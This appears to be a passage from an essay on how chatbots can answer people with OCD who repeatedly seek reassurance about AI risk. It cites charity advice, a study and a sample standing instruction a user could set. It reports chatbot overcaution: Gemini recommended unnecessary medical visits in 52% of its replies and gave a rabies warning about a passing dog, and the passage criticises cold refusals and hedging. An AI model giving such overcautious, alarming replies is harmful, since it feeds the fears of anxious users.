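Refusing to reassure Owen might hurt him more than reassuring him. OCD Action reports research finding that, for people with OCD who weren't in treatment, the jump in anxiety when someone refused them reassurance was worse than the anxiety that kept coming back after they got it. The charity therefore advises relatives to help the person choose to stop the compulsion rather than block it themselves. Even when the person is in treatment, it accepts that relatives will sometimes have to go along with the questions to get through the day, and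 says they should discuss them at a calmer moment.

This is a serious problem for the stepwise reply, because most people a general chatbot talks to are not in treatment for OCD. The research compares people's short-term anxiety, so it doesn't show that reassurance is better for them over months. Still, it is a good reason for the chatbot to start reassuring someone again when stopping clearly makes them panic. It can repeat the first answer and raise the pattern another time.

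A chatbot also can't stop Owen from opening a rival one, and we don't know how often people would do so. If he does, he may feel rejected as well as afraid. Jane, a 24-year-old American interviewed for *It happened to be the perfect thing*, said that using a chatbot felt safer "compared to like friends and therapists". For someone like her, a cold refusal could mean losing the place where she felt least judged. So the chatbot should stop answering one question but still talk about her day, her work or what to cook tomorrow.

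### When caution frightens people

Hedging can be alarming too. Guo and colleagues argue that overcautious answers about health can harm people with anxiety or OCD by keeping them thinking about nearly impossible dangers. They put 21 questions to the web versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen in August 2025. Two of the researchers, who have or have had OCD, supplied the questions.

Gemini recommended unnecessary medical visits in 52% of its replies, GPT-5 in 19% and Qwen in none. When a user wasn't sure whether a passing dog had touched them, Gemini advised washing any area the dog's saliva might have reached and contacting medical authorities about rabies straight away. GPT-5 and Qwen said the risk was very low, but didn't address the user's possible anxiety.

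The study is small. One of the researchers who wrote the questions also labelled the replies, a second rater often disagreed, and each chatbot got only one message per question. Still, the study shows that caution in a chatbot's reply can frighten people.

Guo and colleagues want chatbots to match their caution to the real risk, which would mean different answers for Owen and Callum. A chatbot that told Callum "while this is highly unlikely, nobody can completely rule it out" would repeat Gemini's mistake with the dog. The answer to Owen has to include some doubt, because the doubt is real. The chatbot can state it once, in plain words, without the "however" and "that said" that make a reply sound as if it is building up to bad news.

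The phrase "I can't reassure you" causes similar trouble. A therapist would mean that reassurance doesn't help, but Owen will probably hear that there is nothing reassuring to say. Mind's *Helping someone with OCD* suggests that relatives say "we've agreed I won't answer questions like that", which avoids the problem because both people remember the agreement. A chatbot that has no agreement with Owen should give a reason that is clearly about his asking rather than the danger, such as "I don't think another answer would help".

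### Limits people can set themselves

People can solve part of the consent problem by choosing their own limits on a calm day. Zaboski and colleagues suggest several, though nobody has tested whether they work. A person might first record each time they use the chatbot, what prompted it, what they asked and how they felt afterwards. After a week, Owen might notice that he asks only in bed, and that each answer helps for less time than the last.

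He could then limit himself to one question about AI risk and wait before asking it, for ten minutes at first and later until the next morning. Waiting lets him practice living with the doubt, and by morning he may not want to ask.

A therapist at Sheppard Pratt recommends pausing before typing to consider whether the question feels urgent, whether the aim is to get rid of an uncomfortable feeling, and whether that feeling is closer to distress than to curiosity. If most answers are yes, the question is probably compulsive. This can help someone tell whether they are doing research or seeking comfort, provided they don't spend too long on the answers.

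Many chatbots also accept standing instructions that apply to every conversation. Sheppard Pratt's page offers one that ChatGPT itself wrote, which tells the chatbot that the user has OCD and forbids "reassurance, certainty, or probability estimates". That goes too far for these fears. It would stop the chatbot from telling Callum plainly that the basilisk argument fails, and from giving Owen one honest account of what experts think. Something like this might work better:

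> Answer my question about AI killing or punishing people once a day, in four sentences at most. If I ask again that day, don't answer or give me new figures. Remind me that I made this rule when I was calm, and suggest I put the phone down. Still answer new questions of fact. Ignore the rule if I might hurt myself.

The instruction doesn't mention a diagnosis and works without one. Zaboski and colleagues think telling the chatbot about a diagnosis can help, but they warn people to assume that the company stores whatever they type.

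Standing instructions can fail, and some chatbots don't offer the setting on free plans. Owen might also start checking the instruction compulsively, asking about extinction just to see whether the chatbot still refuses, then adjusting the wording and testing it again. Zaboski and colleagues therefore treat the settings as an addition to practising without reassurance, not a replacement. Owen could write the instruction once, with Ruth or a therapist, and agree not to look at it again until a date they choose.

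The limits needn't cover uses that pass Zaboski and colleagues' stopping rule, where the person stops because they have finished a task, not because they have reached a certain feeling. Owen is a bookkeeper, so a plan that kept him from using a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet would only make his job harder.
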